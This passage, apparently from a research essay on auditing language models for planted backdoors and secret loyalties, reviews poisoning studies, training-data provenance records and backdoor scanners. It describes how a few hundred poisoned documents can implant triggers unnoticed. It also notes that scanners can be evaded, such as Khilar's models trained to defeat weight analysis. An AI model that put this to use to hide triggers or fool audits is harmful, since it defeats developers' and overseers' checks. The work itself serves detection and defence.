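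The effect may also be too fragile for an insider to rely on. The 50.4% rate for wolves dropped to 12.9% when Nief and colleagues removed the system prompt (the standing instructions) that the student had seen in training. The effect disappeared when they trained all the model's parameters instead of a small add-on called a LoRA adapter. Tang and colleagues did get transfer while training all the parameters, but their model had only 160 million. Nobody has shown which result holds for a frontier model.

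### A response that appears nowhere in the data

In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz and colleagues taught models with 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters to give a secret response to a secret prompt, although neither appeared in the training data. The poisoned texts made up less than 0.005% of the tokens, or fewer than 500,000 of the 10 billion used to train the largest model. That is about as many as in the gibberish experiments by Souly and colleagues. The tokens of the secret response appeared among the model's most likely predictions so often that the odds of this happening by chance were below one in 10⁵⁵. Scores on standard benchmarks did not change significantly.

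Bouaziz and colleagues wanted to let the owner of a dataset prove that somebody had trained a model on it. The secret response was a few random tokens, so the experiment doesn't show that an attacker could implant a useful action this way.

The poisoned texts were also conspicuous strings of unrelated words, and a quality filter caught them. But a reviewer who noticed one could not have worked out its purpose. If a user discovered the secret prompt a year later, investigators would not find it in the committed training set and would have to start from the unexplained documents instead.

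### Declaring where data came from

When reading the documents doesn't reveal an insertion, the developer has to declare which model, prompt or person produced them. The subliminal learning experiments show how specific this declaration needs to be, because the researchers gave their teacher models traits in three different ways.

- Nief and colleagues used a system prompt. A record of the model's version alone would name an ordinary, unmodified model, so the record must include the prompt.
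- Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned the teacher with the French backdoor. It has the same base model as a clean copy, so the record needs a fingerprint of the exact parameters.
- For the chess teacher, they added a fixed set of values to the model's internal activity while it ran. This changes neither the prompt nor the stored parameters, so the record must also cover the program that ran the model.

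Each model that generates training data needs its own training-data declaration. Tang and colleagues trained teacher models on documents that expressed a preference for bears, and varied where in each document the preference appeared. Moving it from the end to the start left the teachers' preference about as strong but substantially reduced how much of it they passed on to their students. An auditor therefore can't judge a teacher's influence by questioning it alone, and has to look at its training data. The teacher may itself have learned from an older model, and an auditor who keeps tracing back will eventually reach a model with no records, which has to be accepted or rejected on other grounds.

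Forethought singles out data generated midway through training because someone with access to the partly trained model might be able to tailor harmless-looking data to it. Forethought suggests that developers add such data only after tracking and vetting its origin.

A program may still be able to extract information from data in which a human reader finds nothing. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites work that recovered a teacher model's trait from the data the teacher had generated. The paper's own method identifies traits from changes in the student's parameters, without using the data. Such methods would be useful for checking declared origins, but a loyalty that appears only under a rare condition may be much harder to identify than a general preference.

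Some insertions involve no documents. An insider could change the rule that scores a model's attempts during reinforcement learning, or edit the finished parameters. Forethought suspects that frontier companies don't yet reliably prevent someone from swapping a deployed model for another, which would probably be easier than poisoning. To cover these cases, a developer would have to declare its reward code as well as its training data, and fingerprint the parameters it deploys.

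### What ordinary tests of the model miss

These gaps support the rival view that auditors should test the finished model instead of examining its training data. The model is what can do harm, and testing it covers every way someone could have tampered with it, including through rewards and edited parameters. Testing also works when a developer kept no records.

Ordinary benchmarks won't do the job, as the unchanged scores of Hu and colleagues' poisoned agents showed. An auditor might hope that overall loss, the average error in predicting text, is more sensitive. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, measured something close to this. They pretrained poisoned models and matching clean ones, and compared their perplexity on clean text. The relative increase in perplexity, Δ, roughly followed a power law:

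Δ ≈ C · ε^a

Here ε is the poisoned share of the data, while C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. Halder and colleagues prove that if the loss depends smoothly on the data, a should generally be 2. This is because a fully trained model is at a minimum of the loss. Poison moves the parameters by a distance proportional to ε, and near a minimum the loss rises with the square of that distance. The exponents they measured weren't whole numbers, and they spend most of the paper trying to explain why.

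They studied general damage from random corruption, not backdoors, and used larger poisoned shares than attack studies do, so their law can't predict the effect of 250 documents. But it gives a sense of how sensitive a loss test would have to be. Suppose, for illustration, that poisoning 1% of the data raised perplexity by 10%. If the law held down to 0.00016%, the share of the 13-billion-parameter model's data that 250 documents made up, those documents would raise perplexity by about 0.13% for a = 0.5, 0.0016% for a = 1, and 0.00000026% for a = 2.

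To attribute even a 0.13% increase to poison, an auditor would need a clean model that matched the suspect model in every other respect. Halder and colleagues were able to train one for each comparison, but developers are unlikely to train a second frontier model for an audit.

### Scanning for backdoors

Scanners built to find backdoors do much better than benchmarks. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes one that requires no prior knowledge of the trigger or the behavior and checks for three signs that distinguish backdoored models from clean ones. According to Matsuoka, it detected 36 of 41 models in which a trigger produced a fixed output, and flagged none of 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. In a harder test, it reconstructed a working trigger for most of six models backdoored to write insecure code.

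This is a strong result for an auditor who starts with no clues, but 13 clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still clear all 13 clean models about 5% of the time.

Microsoft's scanner also relies on the model having memorized its trigger. It samples text from the model without a prompt, hoping to find the trigger in the output. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this sampling on a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter, which has no fixed wording. Only one of 512 samples was related to the backdoor.

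*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) tries to find triggers without running the suspect model. The method subtracts a trusted base model's parameters from those of the fine-tuned suspect and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. It then compares the scores with those of a few clean fine-tuned models, because any fine-tuning affects some tokens more than others. In one example, the trigger was "Quartz ledger:" and the top candidate out of 49,152 tokens was "ledger".

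Khilar fixed the method before testing it on new backdoors that made a model agree with a user's wrong answers. The method identified part of the trigger in all 14 cases, in two models with fewer than half a billion parameters. In a separate false-alarm test, it flagged none of six clean models.

Khilar then trained eight more models to evade this measurement. The method failed on all eight, and their backdoors worked as well as before. An insider who knows which scanner the auditor uses could do the same. The method also needs a trusted base model. If someone poisoned pretraining, the base model contains the backdoor too, and subtracting the base model would remove the evidence.

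Other results suggest that scanning gets harder as models grow. Khilar reports that one method of classifying models from their parameters was perfect at 1.5 billion parameters but scored only 0.65 at 7 billion, where 0.5 is chance. The US government's TrojAI program reached a similar conclusion about analyzing the weights of large models. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes one set of test models in which about half had backdoors, with random sentences of 5 to 20 words as both triggers and responses. These backdoors are much closer to the gibberish backdoor than to a secret loyalty.

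Published detection rates may overstate how well detectors work, even for simple backdoors. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* found that detectors did significantly worse when the attacker trained the backdoor into the model either more aggressively or more gently than is usual for test models.

Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, is very effective once the trigger is known. In models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched to French or German when triggered, *LLM Forensics* (2026) found internal features that separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. Matsuoka also describes simple detectors that used a model's internal activity to recognize when it was about to misbehave. Given one case of misbehavior and one normal case, they scored the misbehavior higher more than 99% of the time, even when their builders had no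 examples of the trigger. But those detectors work only when the trigger appears in an input, so they are better suited to monitoring a deployed model than to clearing one before deployment.

None of these scans looked for a broad secret loyalty. The closest evidence comes from the narrow loyalty that Lamerton and Roger studied, which prompting alone never exposed unless the auditor already knew the politician's name.

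### When the trigger is unknown

An auditor can use a data record without guessing the trigger, but the record covers only some of the ways to implant behavior. The table assumes that the auditor has no clues and that the developer kept the records described so far.

| Insertion | What the data record offers | What testing the model offers |
|---|---|---|
| Documents with a fixed trigger phrase, added after collection | They are among the unexplained documents | Microsoft's scanner found 36 of 41 |
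| Documents with a topic as the trigger, added after collection | They are among the unexplained documents | One relevant sample in 512 |
| Text planted on a public page before the crawl | Nothing unexplained | Depends on the trigger, as above |
| Data from a compromised teacher | The teacher's identity and history | Can reveal simple preferences |
| Edits to the finished parameters | The last fingerprint from training doesn't match | May be impossible for specially constructed backdoors |

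The last row draws on results that Khilar summarizes. Cryptographers have proved that someone who constructs a network's parameters directly can hide a backdoor that no efficient auditor could find, even with full access to the parameters. The proofs cover certain simpler networks and some image models, and most of them depend on standard assumptions about which problems are hard to compute. Kaneko argues, however, that an auditor with the parameters should be able to reconstruct a trigger implanted through poisoned data, because the model must have been able to learn it from examples. This is encouraging for model audits, but existing scanners are far from reconstructing triggers reliably.

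Screening documents can produce hundreds of thousands of false alarms, whereas a model audit that wrongly flags a clean model leads to one investigation. An auditor can therefore tolerate a much higher false-alarm rate from a model scanner, as long as developers don't learn to dismiss its warnings.

Forethought compares companies that only audit their models with companies that also keep a tamper-proof record of all training data. It expects audits alone to be insufficient in the end, and thinks the record would give defenders a strong advantage. Yet it would put about 55% of new research effort into audits without a record and 40% into audits with one, because very capable models might arrive before companies have built the records. Forethought calls this a rough note and isn't very confident in it, but the reasoning about timing is sound, because an auditor who has to assess a model next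 month can't ask the developer to go back and fingerprint its data.

When both are available, each makes the other more effective. Unexplained documents give the model auditor a short list of phrases and names to try, instead of having to search every possible trigger. If the auditor has reason to think the poison entered after a certain point, a checkpoint saved before then can serve as the reference model that Khilar's method needs.

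Scan results can also guide the search of the data. A word like "ledger" would appear in many of the 260 million documents in the example, but in far fewer of the documents that a good rerun of the processing leaves unexplained. If a scan finds a working trigger and no unexplained document accounts for it, investigators should check for text planted on the public web, examine the models that generated training data and the reward code, and find out whether anyone changed the parameters after training.
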